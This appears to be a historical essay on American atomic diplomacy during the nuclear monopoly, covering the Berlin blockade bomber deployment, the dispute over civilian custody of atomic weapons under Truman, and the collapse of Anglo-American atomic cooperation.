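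The case that fear of the bomb influenced Stalin is much weaker. The Soviet Union had helped the rebels, missed the deadline and sent in more tanks, all after Hiroshima. Stalin could have done this only if he thought an atomic attack over Iran unlikely, and the American arsenal was still too small to win a war over it. The bomb may still have made him less willing to let the dispute grow into a war. It may also help explain why he let the Azerbaijani government fall in December, although by then he had already withdrawn his troops and still hoped for the oil. *Revisiting the Iranian Crisis of 1946* (Fawcett, 2014) lists the motives of the main governments among the questions that need more work.

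Compellence probably succeeded in Iran, because the United States demanded that the Soviet Union withdraw and it did. But the documented pressure was diplomatic, and it worked alongside a bribe that Iran never delivered. In London, an American official did threaten Molotov with the bomb, but Molotov made no new concessions.

### Bombers near Yugoslavia

*Force without War* (1978), Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan's study of American shows of force, counts a November 1946 bomber flight among the incidents with an atomic element. Yugoslav fighters had forced down one American transport plane that August and shot down another. In the November flight, six B-29s went to Germany and along the edge of Soviet-controlled territory.

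The flight had no obvious demand to enforce. The United States had given Yugoslavia 48 hours in August to release the surviving airmen, and Yugoslavia had done so long before the bombers came. That real ultimatum may be the source of the 48 hours in Jackson's story. The flight could still have been a warning against further attacks, which would make it deterrence. The use of B-29s does not make it an atomic threat, whether to compel or to deter, because most B-29s could not carry an atomic bomb.

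## The Berlin blockade and the bombers sent to Britain

In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, the United States sent about sixty B-29s to Britain. The deployment became the best-known supposed atomic threat of the monopoly years, although none of the aircraft could carry an atomic bomb.

### Why Stalin closed the roads

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a zone of Germany and a sector of Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside the Soviet zone. The Western governments had a written right to reach the city by air but not by land. *To Save a City* (Miller 1998), an Air Force history of the airlift, traces the air right to November 1945, when the four powers agreed on three air corridors for flight safety.

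By 1948 the Western governments had given up on running Germany jointly with the Soviet Union. On 1 June they agreed on steps towards a West German state, and on 18 June they announced a new currency for their zones. Stalin feared that a revived Germany would join a bloc against him. In March he had told German communists, who expected to do badly in Berlin's autumn elections, that "perhaps we can kick them out", meaning the Western powers. That spring his officials interfered with Western trains and watched how the Americans reacted. The full blockade began on 24 June and affected two million people.

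The political scientist Avey shows in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* that the currency was a secondary grievance. On 3 August Stalin refused to lift the blockade in return for talks on the currency alone, and warned the Western ambassadors that once a West German government existed there would be nothing left to discuss. He wanted the Western powers to abandon the new state or, failing that, to leave Berlin. The Soviet Union, which had no atomic bombs, was therefore using the blockade to compel them to change course.

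### Leave, fight or fly

Several American leaders doubted that they could stay in Berlin. Miller finds that only Bevin and General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, argued for holding the city from the beginning. Secretary of State George Marshall had reservations, but on 30 June he announced that the United States would remain and supply the city by air. Truman confirmed this the next day, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Joint Chiefs were still pessimistic on 19 July. *Bomber*, Meilinger's (2012) history of Strategic Air Command, quotes their view that long-term supply by air was "not feasible" and that without land routes the Western position would become untenable.

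Clay wanted to force the road open. His first plan was to send combat engineers up the autobahn to fix a bridge that the Soviets said needed repairs. His British counterpart, General Brian Robertson, told him this would mean war and that Britain would not support it. Army Secretary Kenneth Royall then ordered Clay to do nothing that risked war. In late July the Joint Chiefs let him plan a convoy as a last resort, and by September he had planned for a regiment, an engineer battalion and several truck companies to deliver 1,000 tons a day. The Pentagon had already pointed out that the road was 125 miles long and averaged three bridges a mile.

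Clay believed the Soviets were bluffing. They had made no preparations to stop a convoy, but their chief of staff in Germany later said this was because Soviet intelligence had seen no sign of one coming. Former Soviet officers told historians that their troops would have regarded a convoy as an invasion and might well have opened fire.

The airlift began as a way to gain time. LeMay, the Air Force commander in Europe, delivered about 80 tons a day in the first week, using worn C-47 transports. On 22 July the National Security Council, with Truman presiding, decided to add larger C-54s, according to the State Department's *Record of Teletype Conference* (1948). Two days later the American ambassador in London reported that Bevin thought time now favored the West in Berlin, because the airlift would surprise the Soviets and wear them down (Douglas, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas)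 to the Secretary of State*, 1948). American and British aircraft eventually carried more than 5,600 tons a day.

Enlarging the airlift made it harder for the United States to start an atomic war. Halfmoon, that year's war plan, called for the C-54s to carry SAC's men and equipment overseas, and Vandenberg resisted sending most of the planes to Germany. According to Moody, SAC could not have mounted a full-scale attack unless the airlift stopped and released the transports. A government preparing to use its atomic monopoly would have been reluctant to give up those planes.

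Truman did not send Stalin an atomic ultimatum. In a telegram to London on 20 July, Marshall (1948) proposed approaching Stalin secretly and, if that failed, appealing to the United Nations. The talks that followed broke down on 7 September, and Truman thought war was close. That month, the National Security Council's paper NSC-30 called for the country to be ready to use atomic weapons. Truman assured Forrestal the same month that he would use them if he had to, but he did so in private, so the assurance could not have served as a threat to Moscow.

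### How the bombers came to Britain

The idea of sending bombers to Britain came from Bevin. On 26 June he told Ambassador Douglas that American and British military chiefs should consider sending more heavy bombers to Europe. He did not expect the bombers to be of much military use, but he thought they would convince Moscow that the West was serious. Robertson passed the suggestion to Clay, who asked Washington for B-29s the next day. Some officials in Washington were surprised at how easily the British agreed, which suggests they thought the idea was American.

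Bevin cleared the deployment on 28 June, but on 2 July he asked the Americans to wait because talks with Moscow seemed possible. The cabinet approved the deployment on 13 July, and Bevin now wanted the aircraft to arrive before he met Britain's western European allies on the 19th. Some State Department officials complained that the British had missed the "psychological moment". The National Security Council agreed to the move on 15 July, with Truman's approval.

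| Bomber group | Where it went | When | Able to carry atomic bombs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301st | Fürstenfeldbruck, Germany | One squadron before the blockade, two more by 2 July | No |
| 28th | Scampton, England | 17 to 18 July | No |
| 307th | Marham and Waddington, England | 17 to 18 July | No |
| 2nd | Lakenheath, England, with one squadron in Germany | Early August, when the 301st went home | No |
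| 509th | Stayed in New Mexico | First sent to Europe in July 1949 | Yes |

The American embassy in London announced on 16 July that sixty B-29 Superfortresses were coming for temporary duty. According to the newspaper report *Blockade of Berlin*, Air Force officials in Washington would say only that this was part of normal training, but political circles in London took it as a major show of force. The Air Force undermined its own explanation on 21 July, when its spokesman gave reporters figures showing that by August the United States would have more than doubled its armed air strength in Europe since the crisis began (*U.S. Must Exhaust All Avenues For Negotiation*).

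In July 1948 only the 509th group had B-29s modified to carry atomic bombs. More modified aircraft were ready by September, but their crews needed months of training. The United States sent no atomic weapons to Britain with the bombers. Meilinger adds that the crews believed they were on a training exercise, and quotes LeMay's later remark that the aircraft "didn't have the capability of much of anything". LeMay had some motive to disparage the SAC he inherited, but aircraft records support him on the atomic question. The runway at Scampton was too short even for a fully loaded B-29.

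The bombers could still drop ordinary bombs. LeMay later said that he and Clay had planned to use the planes if fighting broke out in Germany, and the bombers could have supported Clay's convoy if Soviet troops had resisted it.

### A threat, a reassurance or a foothold?

In his diary, Forrestal gave three reasons for the deployment. It would show Americans how seriously their government took the crisis. It would give the Air Force practice and get the British used to having foreign bombers on their soil. Finally, once the aircraft were there, they would become "somewhat of an accepted fixture", whereas the British might refuse to admit them if the situation got worse. He did not list frightening Stalin as a reason. The State Department did not seem to expect an attack. Irish Legation, Washington DC (1948), reported being told on 16 July that Soviet plans for expansion in Europe had not yet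 reached the point of requiring war.

The Air Force had wanted the bases for years. In 1946 its commander, General Carl Spaatz, informally agreed with the head of the Royal Air Force to prepare British airfields for B-29s, and American war plans depended on them. The July 1948 deployment was supposed to last thirty days, but the Air Force extended it to sixty and then ninety. In November the British Air Ministry told Washington that it assumed the arrangement would be long-term. General Leon Johnson, who commanded the American airmen in Britain, later marvelled that one great power had moved into another's country without a formal agreement. The bases were the deployment's most lasting result, and Britain provided them willingly.

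It is less clear that anyone intended an atomic threat. Bevin wanted to signal determination, but Moody finds no mention of atomic weapons in Bevin's proposal and suggests that Bevin may not have known that only some B-29s could carry them. The public was likely to think of Hiroshima anyway. Spaatz, by then retired, encouraged the association in *Newsweek*, calculating that a group of B-29s with atomic bombs matched 79,200 older bombers loaded with TNT. He added that Soviet Russia had noticed such demonstrations.

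Soviet intelligence reported the arrival of both groups. Miller thinks it is unclear whether Soviet leaders knew that the aircraft had no atomic weapons, while Avey thinks they probably did and that this helps explain why they barely reacted. Neither cites a Soviet document that settles the matter. The Politburo's only known military discussion of the crisis, on 30 June, was about air defence, especially around Moscow. It took place more than two weeks before the bombers reached Britain, so it cannot have been a response to their arrival.

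Soviet leaders had clearer warnings of atomic attack than the deployment. Earlier that year *Newsweek* had published remarks by General George Kenney, then commander of SAC, describing atomic attacks on Moscow, Leningrad and other cities. The Soviet embassy protested on 9 June, before the blockade began. The prospect of atomic bombing could therefore have made Stalin cautious even without the sixty unmodified B-29s.

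### Did the monopoly limit the blockade?

The monopoly did not prevent the blockade. Avey argues that Stalin acted instead of waiting a year for his own bomb because the West German state would already exist by then. But he also argues that the monopoly restrained how Stalin carried out the blockade. A country without atomic weapons can confront one that has them if it keeps the danger to its opponent small, so that the opponent has little to gain from using them.

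Much of what the Soviets did fits this description. They tested Western reactions before closing the routes, and chose an isolated city whose loss would not have directly threatened the rest of western Europe. They made no preparations for a wider war. Their officers kept working with Western ones at the Berlin Air Safety Center, which managed the flights that were defeating the blockade. They did not jam the radar, although jamming would have seriously disrupted the airlift without violence.

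The Soviets also left gaps in the blockade. Food, coal and other goods kept reaching the western sectors from the surrounding Soviet zone, both legally and on the black market. An American intelligence office reported in October 1948 that this trade still met the vast majority of the western sectors' needs. If that was right, the Soviet Union could have made the airlift fail by sealing off the city more completely.

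Avey admits that no "smoking gun" links any particular Soviet decision in the crisis to the American bomb. He also accepts that Moscow allowed the trade partly for economic reasons and partly because it could not fully close the zone. Stalin also had no need to disrupt the airlift at first, since officials on both sides expected it to fail. Miller suggests that Soviet leaders underestimated it because they remembered how the German air force had failed to supply its army at Stalingrad. Once the airlift was working, stopping it by force would have meant firing the first shot in a war with the United States. The Soviet Union had good reasons to avoid that so soon after the war with Germany, even without the American bomb.

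Miller emphasises mutual caution and the airlift, which he says succeeded partly because it stayed within limits that both sides already understood from dealing with each other in Germany. The Western powers also cut off their zones' trade with the Soviet zone, including coal and steel, and this counter-blockade gave Stalin another reason to settle. These accounts are compatible with Avey's. The airlift and the counter-blockade explain why Stalin's pressure failed, while fear of an atomic war may help explain why he accepted failure instead of using force. Miller himself believes the monopoly deterred Stalin from a military solution.

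To end the blockade, the Western powers agreed to attend another conference of foreign ministers. There the Soviet government accepted an obligation to keep the routes to Berlin working normally. It did not stop the creation of West Germany. Bevin did not trust the settlement at first, and in late April he urged Washington not to stop the airlift or let it run down, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949).

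### Coercion, deterrence or restraint?

Nobody attached a demand to the bomber deployment, so it was not compellence. It was at most weak deterrence, and it did more to reassure allies and secure bases. The nuclear monopoly as a whole probably deterred Stalin from attacking the airlift planes or the garrisons, but the evidence is his general caution, which had several causes.

Truman's handling of the crisis is better evidence of restraint than most of what happened during the monopoly. The blockade was a real provocation, and his general in Germany wanted to challenge it directly. Truman chose the airlift even though his military chiefs doubted it would work, and in the same week he refused to transfer custody of the bombs to the armed forces. However, the small arsenal would have made an atomic war over Berlin a terrible gamble, and he had less need to consider one as the airlift improved.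 The United States also accepted no lasting limit on its position, since it kept its sector of Berlin and got the West German state it wanted.

### The lesson officials drew

American leaders did not think at the time that the B-29s had contributed directly to settling the crisis. Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, argues that they changed their minds as they forgot the details. The B-29s had carried no atomic weapons, but by 1950 American leaders remembered the deployment as proof that such weapons could influence an opponent if the United States moved them quietly and avoided open threats.

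On 8 July 1950, two weeks after the Korean War began, LeMay received orders to send B-29s to Britain again. This time the aircraft could carry atomic bombs, and LeMay proposed that they take the bombs without their nuclear cores. The American ambassador called Attlee out of a cabinet meeting to ask for permission. Attlee suspected that Washington meant the flight as a demonstration to Moscow, which he thought would be wrong. His cabinet agreed on condition that the two governments made the flight look routine, and the *New York Times* reported it as a "normal rotation". Dingman believes that Acheson, now Secretary of State, was at least as interested in impressing the British, because he feared they would press for a compromise peace in Korea.

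At the end of July, with North Korean troops closing in on the Americans around the port of Pusan, Truman sent ten more atomic-capable B-29s to Guam, again without cores. He may have hoped to deter China from entering the war or invading Taiwan. The *New York Times* reported the deployment on 1 August, and Dingman thinks Acheson was probably behind the leak.

China did not invade Taiwan, but its best troops moved to the north-east and in August began preparing to fight in Korea. Dingman finds no certain evidence that Chinese or Soviet intelligence understood the flight to Guam as a warning. The bombers had returned to the United States before Chinese forces began crossing the Yalu River into Korea that autumn.

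## Civilian control and presidential custody of the bomb

From the start of 1947, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held the nuclear cores of American atomic bombs. The armed forces could train crews and draw up war plans, but they could not get a working bomb until the president ordered the AEC to hand one over. When American B-29s took atomic bombs to Britain and Guam in 1950, the cores stayed in the United States with the AEC. This arrangement kept working weapons from the officers who most wanted them ready for use, but it would not have stopped a president who wanted a war.

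### The Atomic Energy Act

In the autumn of 1945, Congress began considering who should run atomic energy. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored a bill under which a part-time board would govern the programme through a full-time administrator and deputy. The bill would have allowed serving military officers to sit on the board and hold both full-time posts. Scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned against military oversight, which the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes as a threat to future research.

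Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut sponsored the rival bill, which became law and put five full-time civilian commissioners and a civilian general manager in charge. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) gives three reasons for choosing civilians: scientists would cooperate more readily, the arrangement would look better abroad, and under the Constitution civilians answerable to the president should control such a force. None of these reasons was about making the bomb harder to use, although many supporters of civilian control saw the issue as a choice between war and peace.

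The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the owner of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. The president had to transfer all existing weapons to the AEC, which could build new ones only with his express consent, renewed at least once a year.

The armed services kept some influence through a Military Liaison Committee, which Senator Arthur Vandenberg had added to the bill. The AEC had to consult the committee on anything the committee considered relevant to military uses. The committee could appeal AEC decisions to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and either secretary could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final.

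The Act also let the president order the AEC to transfer weapons to the services for any purpose he thought national defence required. He could do so without the consent of Congress or the AEC and without declaring an emergency. The Act therefore kept generals from obtaining weapons without civilian approval, but it did not limit the president's power to release them.

### The armed services ask for the bombs

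Truman made the transfer on 31 December 1946 through Executive Order 9816, which PocketLaw reprints. The Army had handed over the stockpile in the preceding weeks. Groves took command of a new joint organisation, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which trained military personnel to handle atomic weapons. Its staff worked beside the AEC's at Sandia Base in New Mexico, and the two groups distrusted each other.

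The services soon asked for the bombs back. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the armed forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be prepared at all times. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs too complicated for soldiers to maintain. In February 1948 an AEC study recommended that the commission keep custody and review the question the following year.

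The Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia that month made the military more insistent. By mid-April, the two sides had agreed on a procedure for transferring the weapons quickly in an emergency. They met in New Mexico in late May to discuss the remaining issues. Bradbury argued that inspecting the bombs was also a form of research, since skilled staff noticed ways to improve them. The next day General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves, said that the bombs should be under a single military command and that the men who would use a weapon in battle had to have handled and repaired it. In a memorandum afterwards, he warned that a job with "two masters" might not get done because of confusion rather than neglect.

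Donald Carpenter, a former arms company executive who had replaced Brereton, thought a compromise was possible in which the military would take the bombs and AEC scientists would keep access to them for research. Lilienthal refused on 18 June, but a week later he admitted that the AEC could not keep custody of any weapons sent to bases overseas.

The military had a reasonable case, because transferring the bombs between organisations during a Soviet attack might lose time or lead to mistakes. Bradbury's doubts about military competence would also weaken as the services trained people, which they were doing as fast as they could. Lilienthal therefore needed an argument for civilian custody that would still hold once the soldiers had learned the work.

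### Fifteen minutes at the White House

Truman heard both sides on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Berlin blockade. The meeting lasted fifteen minutes, according to Lilienthal's notes, published as the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948). Forrestal brought the Secretaries of the Army and the Air Force, and a formal request for custody of the entire stockpile. Besides the points Nichols had made, the request included the arguments that the services could spread the bombs among suitable bases and would help improve the bombs' design. The Joint Chiefs and all three service secretaries supported it.

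According to *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025), the presentation went badly. Forrestal's deputy began reading a long letter aloud until Truman snapped, "I can read." Lilienthal set the technical questions aside and told Truman that the president would have to decide as the country's chief magistrate, not only as commander of its armed forces. He said the AEC could transfer the bombs effectively if Truman ever declared an emergency. Truman laughed when Lilienthal added that for the AEC to lecture him on atomic policy would be like teaching grandmother how to spin.

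Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, compared the bomb to a product that a company improves by listening to its salesmen. He mentioned a scientist at Los Alamos who did not think the country ought to use it. Truman agreed that the country should not use it "unless we absolutely have to", and called the bomb a means of wiping out women and children. Royall, the Secretary of the Army, objected that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy was going into weapons, and that this made no sense if the country was not going to use them.

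Lilienthal began dictating his notes as soon as he got back to his office, so he probably remembered the meeting well. But he had just won an argument, and the remark about women and children strongly supported his side. Forrestal's diary entry, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), does not include the remark. He wrote that Truman considered the use of the bomb his own responsibility and intended to keep that responsibility. The entry is short, so Forrestal may have left the remark out. The two accounts are compatible, but only Lilienthal's notes describe Truman as repelled by the weapon.

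Truman told his cabinet two days later that he had refused the request. In his public statement of 24 July, reproduced by the Truman Library (1948), he called custody of atomic weapons a proper function of the civil authorities and said he had directed every effort towards keeping the American lead in those weapons. In a letter that reached Forrestal on 6 August, he gave his reasons as public policy, the close connection between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system, and the general world situation, but did not cite the killing of civilians.

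Truman left open the possibility of transferring custody to the military. Forrestal reported being told that the president might reconsider after the November 1948 election. Earlier that year, Truman had told the AEC commissioners that the military perhaps had a point. Whatever he felt about the weapon, he was running for re-election and had good reason not to give the military custody of atomic bombs during the Berlin crisis.

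### NSC-30 and Truman's assurance

Custody was separate from the decision to use the bomb, and in early 1948 the government had no written policy on that decision. In May Royall, the civilian head of the Army, asked the National Security Council for one. According to Wellerstein, Royall had heard that some people doubted on moral grounds whether the country should use atomic weapons at all. He also did not know who would give the order, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs, rather than the president, might authorise an attack.

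The National Security Council's staff answered in September with NSC-30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, which reached three main conclusions. The armed forces had to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and should plan accordingly. The president would decide whether to use them in a war. The government should not decide in advance whether, or under what circumstances, it would use them.

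The staff thought the United States would gain little by promising to use the bomb, since the military would plan for it anyway. A promise not to use it, or even a public debate, seemed dangerous because Soviet officials might then doubt that the United States would use the bomb, and attack. The staff also wanted to avoid putting a moral question to the American people before an emergency. They called it "dangerously delusive" for the United States to limit its own use of the bomb before the Soviet Union accepted international control.

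NSC-30 therefore restricted the generals but not the United States itself. The staff wanted political as well as military judgement in the choice of targets, but they ruled out a binding promise, which would have been the clearest form of restraint.

The State Department had little time to consider so important a paper. Butterworth noted in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs* that it had reached him only hours before comments were due. Allen (1948) agreed with the paper in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, but pointed out that the president might not be free to refuse to use the bomb. He thought that once a war had begun, the public would not accept American casualties that atomic bombs might have prevented, and might force their use "even if the chief executive were inclined against it".

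Truman gave NSC-30 what Wellerstein calls tacit approval. A few days later, military leaders briefed him on plans for storage sites in Britain, which would allow the bombs to be used ten days sooner. Truman said he prayed he would never have to make the decision to use them, but that "no one need have a misgiving" about whether he would. The same day, his budget director, James Webb, told Lilienthal that Forrestal was pressing the president to commit to using the bomb and had made little progress.

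The assurance rules out the strongest form of the "would not" reading, in which Truman had privately decided never to use the bomb again. There is no sign that he was deceiving his generals to keep them quiet. His remarks to Lilienthal and to the generals are consistent if he hated the weapon, did not want to settle the question before he had to, and expected to use it if the Soviet Union started a major war.

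### How the AEC lost custody

The AEC's possession of the bombs became something of a formality even before the monopoly ended. From June 1949 military personnel did most of the inspection and maintenance at the storage depots under AEC supervision. At one depot, code-named Site Baker, the AEC had eleven people and the military about 500, including two bomb assembly teams of 77 men each and some 200 guards. The civilians could not have stopped the soldiers from taking the weapons, so they relied on the soldiers' willingness to obey the law.

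In June 1950, shortly before the Korean War, Truman began letting the armed forces take custody of the weapons piece by piece. The dates below come from the Department of Defense's history, except for the date of the shipment to Britain. The history puts that shipment in June 1950 but describes it as a response to the war, which began on 25 June, so July is much more likely.

| When | What the president approved for the armed forces | Who held the cores |
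|---|---|---|
| June 1950 | 90 sets of non-nuclear bomb parts, for training | AEC |
| July 1950 | Non-nuclear parts to store in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier | AEC |
| April 1951 | A small number of nuclear cores, which went to Guam in late June | Air Force for those few, AEC for the rest |
| September 1952 | Custody of all weapons overseas, and of as many at home as readiness required | Still mostly the AEC |
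| June 1953 | Cores to match the parts stored on ships and at overseas sites where no other country's consent was needed | Divided between the two |

Each step before April 1951 left the AEC with the nuclear cores, without which the bombs could not produce an atomic explosion. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor as AEC chairman, learned indirectly that the Joint Chiefs had asked for cores as well, and telephoned the White House. Truman had already decided to approve the request when he saw Dean on the afternoon of 6 April. He made General Hoyt Vandenberg his personal representative for custody of the weapons. Dean left with the impression that the State Department and the AEC would still have a say before anyone used them.

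The President and the Bomb's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952) shows that in June of that year the government still had no settled procedure for advising the president on using atomic weapons. In September 1952 Truman approved a policy that gave the Defense Department custody of many bombs, but only the president could order their use. According to an official history in the documents collected by ICAAD, a human rights group, the Defense Department had physical control of most of the stockpile by 1956.

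Civilian custody lasted while the United States had few bombs, kept them at home and was not at war. It gave way within a year of the start of the Korean War. Nothing during the monopoly had tested it as severely, except perhaps the Berlin blockade.

### Wellerstein's account of Truman

Wellerstein explains this history through Truman's experience in August 1945. In his account, which Ross summarises, Truman barely made a decision about Hiroshima. He inherited a project that was already running without him, and his one real contribution was to support Stimson in sparing Kyoto, the old capital. Stimson had exaggerated the difference between the two cities, so Truman believed Hiroshima was a military base. When he understood what the bombs had done, he took control of the weapons. Wellerstein concludes that Truman kept that control "because he wanted the power to make sure they were not used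 again".

This explains why Truman kept making the same remark when custody came up. When the commissioners told him about the military's request for the bombs in early 1948, he said, "I certainly don't want to have to use them again, ever." He said much the same in May, after they had described the latest tests. But he also valued the bomb as a deterrent. In the May conversation he wished that "Stalin and his boys" could see one of the explosions, because then there would be no question of another war.

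The transfer of cores in 1951 is harder to explain if Truman was determined to keep the bomb from the generals. Wellerstein sees it as half of an unspoken bargain, in which Truman gave military leaders custody of a few weapons and they accepted that the armed forces answered to civilians. Truman was about to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea, and wanted the other military leaders' support. The timing fits, since he fired MacArthur five days after his meeting with Dean. But an unspoken bargain leaves little evidence, and Truman could also have sent the cores to Guam simply because he feared a wider war.

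Reviewers have mostly admired the book. The Truman Library Institute's *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026) announced a prize for it and called it a "bold and arresting interpretation". Wellerstein's own page of reviews quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who writes that Truman checked military encroachment on the bomb more forcefully than any later president. The same page quotes Publishers Weekly, which called the book "a remarkable act of reading between the lines". Publishers Weekly meant this as praise, but reading between the lines is also the weak point of any argument about what Truman privately felt.

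Ross accepts the main argument but lists decisions that are hard to reconcile with it, including Truman's choice of Baruch, his support for atomic tests and his approval of the hydrogen bomb. He thinks Wellerstein could have better shown Truman's lasting influence by following it into later administrations. Lauder, a former CIA official, is surprised that the book does not cite the political scientist Warner Schilling, who argued that Truman and most other presidents decided as little as possible to keep their options open. He thinks this idea would have helped Wellerstein.

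Truman may instead have kept the bomb from the military simply to avoid commitments. That would explain why he left the bombs in civilian custody in July 1948, offered to reconsider after the election, let NSC-30 put off the question of use, and gave up a few cores when the pressure grew. But it would have given him no reason to keep telling people that he never wanted to use the bomb again. Those remarks favour Wellerstein's explanation, but Wellerstein takes most of the ones from 1948 from Lilienthal's diary, and Truman was usually talking to commissioners who agreed with him. The remarks are good evidence that Truman hated the idea of using the bomb and weaker evidence that this was why he kept it from the military.

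### One man's decision and a secret arsenal

Civilian custody made some difference to the risk of war. If the services had held the bombs in 1948 and Royall's suggestion had prevailed, the Joint Chiefs could have ordered an atomic attack themselves. As it was, they would have had to ask Truman twice, once for the bombs and once for permission to use them. Ross reports Wellerstein's view that earlier and fuller military control might have made the atomic age far more destructive. But nobody has found a commander who tried to use a bomb during the monopoly and failed because the AEC had it.

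The delay was also modest. That year's war plan, Halfmoon, already allowed about 15 days between a Soviet invasion and the first atomic raids, so the paperwork for an emergency transfer would probably not have postponed the raids.

The same arrangement left the decision to one person. Lilienthal won the custody dispute in July 1948 partly by telling Truman that nobody understood the question better. That was a sound argument for peace while the president was reluctant to use the bomb, but a reckless successor would have inherited the same power. He could have ordered the AEC to deliver the bombs and the Air Force to drop them, and the Act gave no one the right to refuse. Truman's judgement was therefore the main restraint on the United States in an atomic crisis, along with the small size of the arsenal.

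Congress was poorly placed to provide a check. The Act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, which the AEC had to keep "fully and currently informed". Yet in January 1949 McMahon, the committee's new chairman, told an audience in Detroit that he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them. The FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* quotes him asking whether it was "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The official total for 1948 was 50. The committee was legally entitled to the figure, so either the AEC was withholding it or the members had not insisted on it.

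Secrecy was strict even inside the White House. When the AEC reported to Truman on the stockpile in April 1947, it left the number of bombs blank, and Lilienthal told him the figure aloud. Anyone who passed on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act's ban on sharing industrial information applied even to Britain.

McMahon was undecided about publishing the size of the stockpile. There was a serious argument against it, since in 1947 Stalin would have learned from the true figure how little he had to fear. But without it, members of Congress could not tell whether the arsenal was too weak to defend Europe or large enough to tempt someone into a war.

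Civilian officials also had little basis for judging whether the country needed more bombs. In May 1949 the military liaison committee sent the AEC much larger requirements, which Lilienthal thought arbitrary. Truman ordered a review, and its draft recommended a large increase before he had announced the Soviet test. Lilienthal complained that the AEC, the civilian agency that owned the bombs, had seen no evidence to support the increase. The congressmen who funded the bombs did not know how many there were. The government first published the current size of its arsenal in May 2010.

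## Secrecy, uranium and the treatment of allies and islanders

The secrecy that kept Congress from knowing the size of the arsenal also shut out Britain, which had helped the United States build the bomb. Accounts centred on the Soviet Union tend to omit this, although the United States had far more power over its allies and a few hundred Pacific islanders than over Stalin.

### What Roosevelt promised Churchill

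In 1941 Britain became the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, as Andrew Brown recounts in a chapter published by Harvard's Belfer Center. It then pooled its work with the American project, which had the money and the space for large plants. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else "without each other's consent". Scientists working on the same problems in both countries would share what they knew, but the two governments would decide case by case whether to share the design of large plants. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members would allocate materials. In return, Churchill let the American president decide what Britain could gain from atomic industry after the war.

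The sharing arrangements were for completing the wartime project, so an American official could argue that they had lapsed when Japan surrendered. The consent clause had no such limit. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to extend the sharing in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. Their note of the conversation, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), said that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after the war until both governments agreed to end it. They also rejected telling the world about the bomb to prepare for international control, and ordered enquiries into Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had been urging them to do so.

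Congress had approved neither of these large promises. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials did not have an authenticated text of the Hyde Park note, so Stimson had to ask London for one. Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, enclosed a photograph of the note, which a "trusted officer" carried over by air.

### How Britain lost access

Truman seemed at first to renew the partnership. On 16 November 1945, the day after their public declaration on international control, he, Attlee and Mackenzie King signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. The three governments soon disagreed about what this meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic affairs, gives the fullest summary.

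Britain announced in early 1946 that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and it wanted American help. The American members of the Combined Policy Committee doubted that they should help with such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also pointed out that the United Nations Charter required governments to register their agreements, so a new atomic agreement might become public just as talks on international control were beginning.

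Attlee complained to Truman that the Americans cooperated readily over raw materials, where they gained, but much less over information. He argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to the results. Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain to build a plutonium plant. According to State Department files, Attlee urged Mackenzie King to support the British reading, but King declined.

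Attlee had the better case, because an American draft of the agreement that was to replace the Quebec Agreement had provided for exchanging the information each country needed for its own programme. Truman may not have known what his officials had offered, but his interpretation was still a retreat from that offer.

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 then ended most of the exchange by banning the sharing of industrial information. It also set a penalty of up to twenty years in prison for passing on atomic secrets to secure an advantage for any foreign country, friendly or not. Most members of Congress voted on the act without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. In June 1947, Bevin told the American ambassador that people in London felt the United States had not kept its wartime promises. The ambassador answered that the law left the United States no choice (State Department (1947)).

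In January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. The loss of American help was one reason, but they also wanted a weapon that did not depend on Washington. Britain had been developing its research establishment at Harwell since 1946, and Attlee had told Commonwealth leaders that he was sceptical about control through international inspectors (DFAT's *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers*). In October 1951, two years after the monopoly ended, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) amended the rules on sharing certain atomic secrets with other nations. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952.

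The danger of leaks was real. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. But American officials did not learn this until after the Soviet test, so his spying cannot explain why they cut Britain off in 1946.

### Buying up the world's uranium

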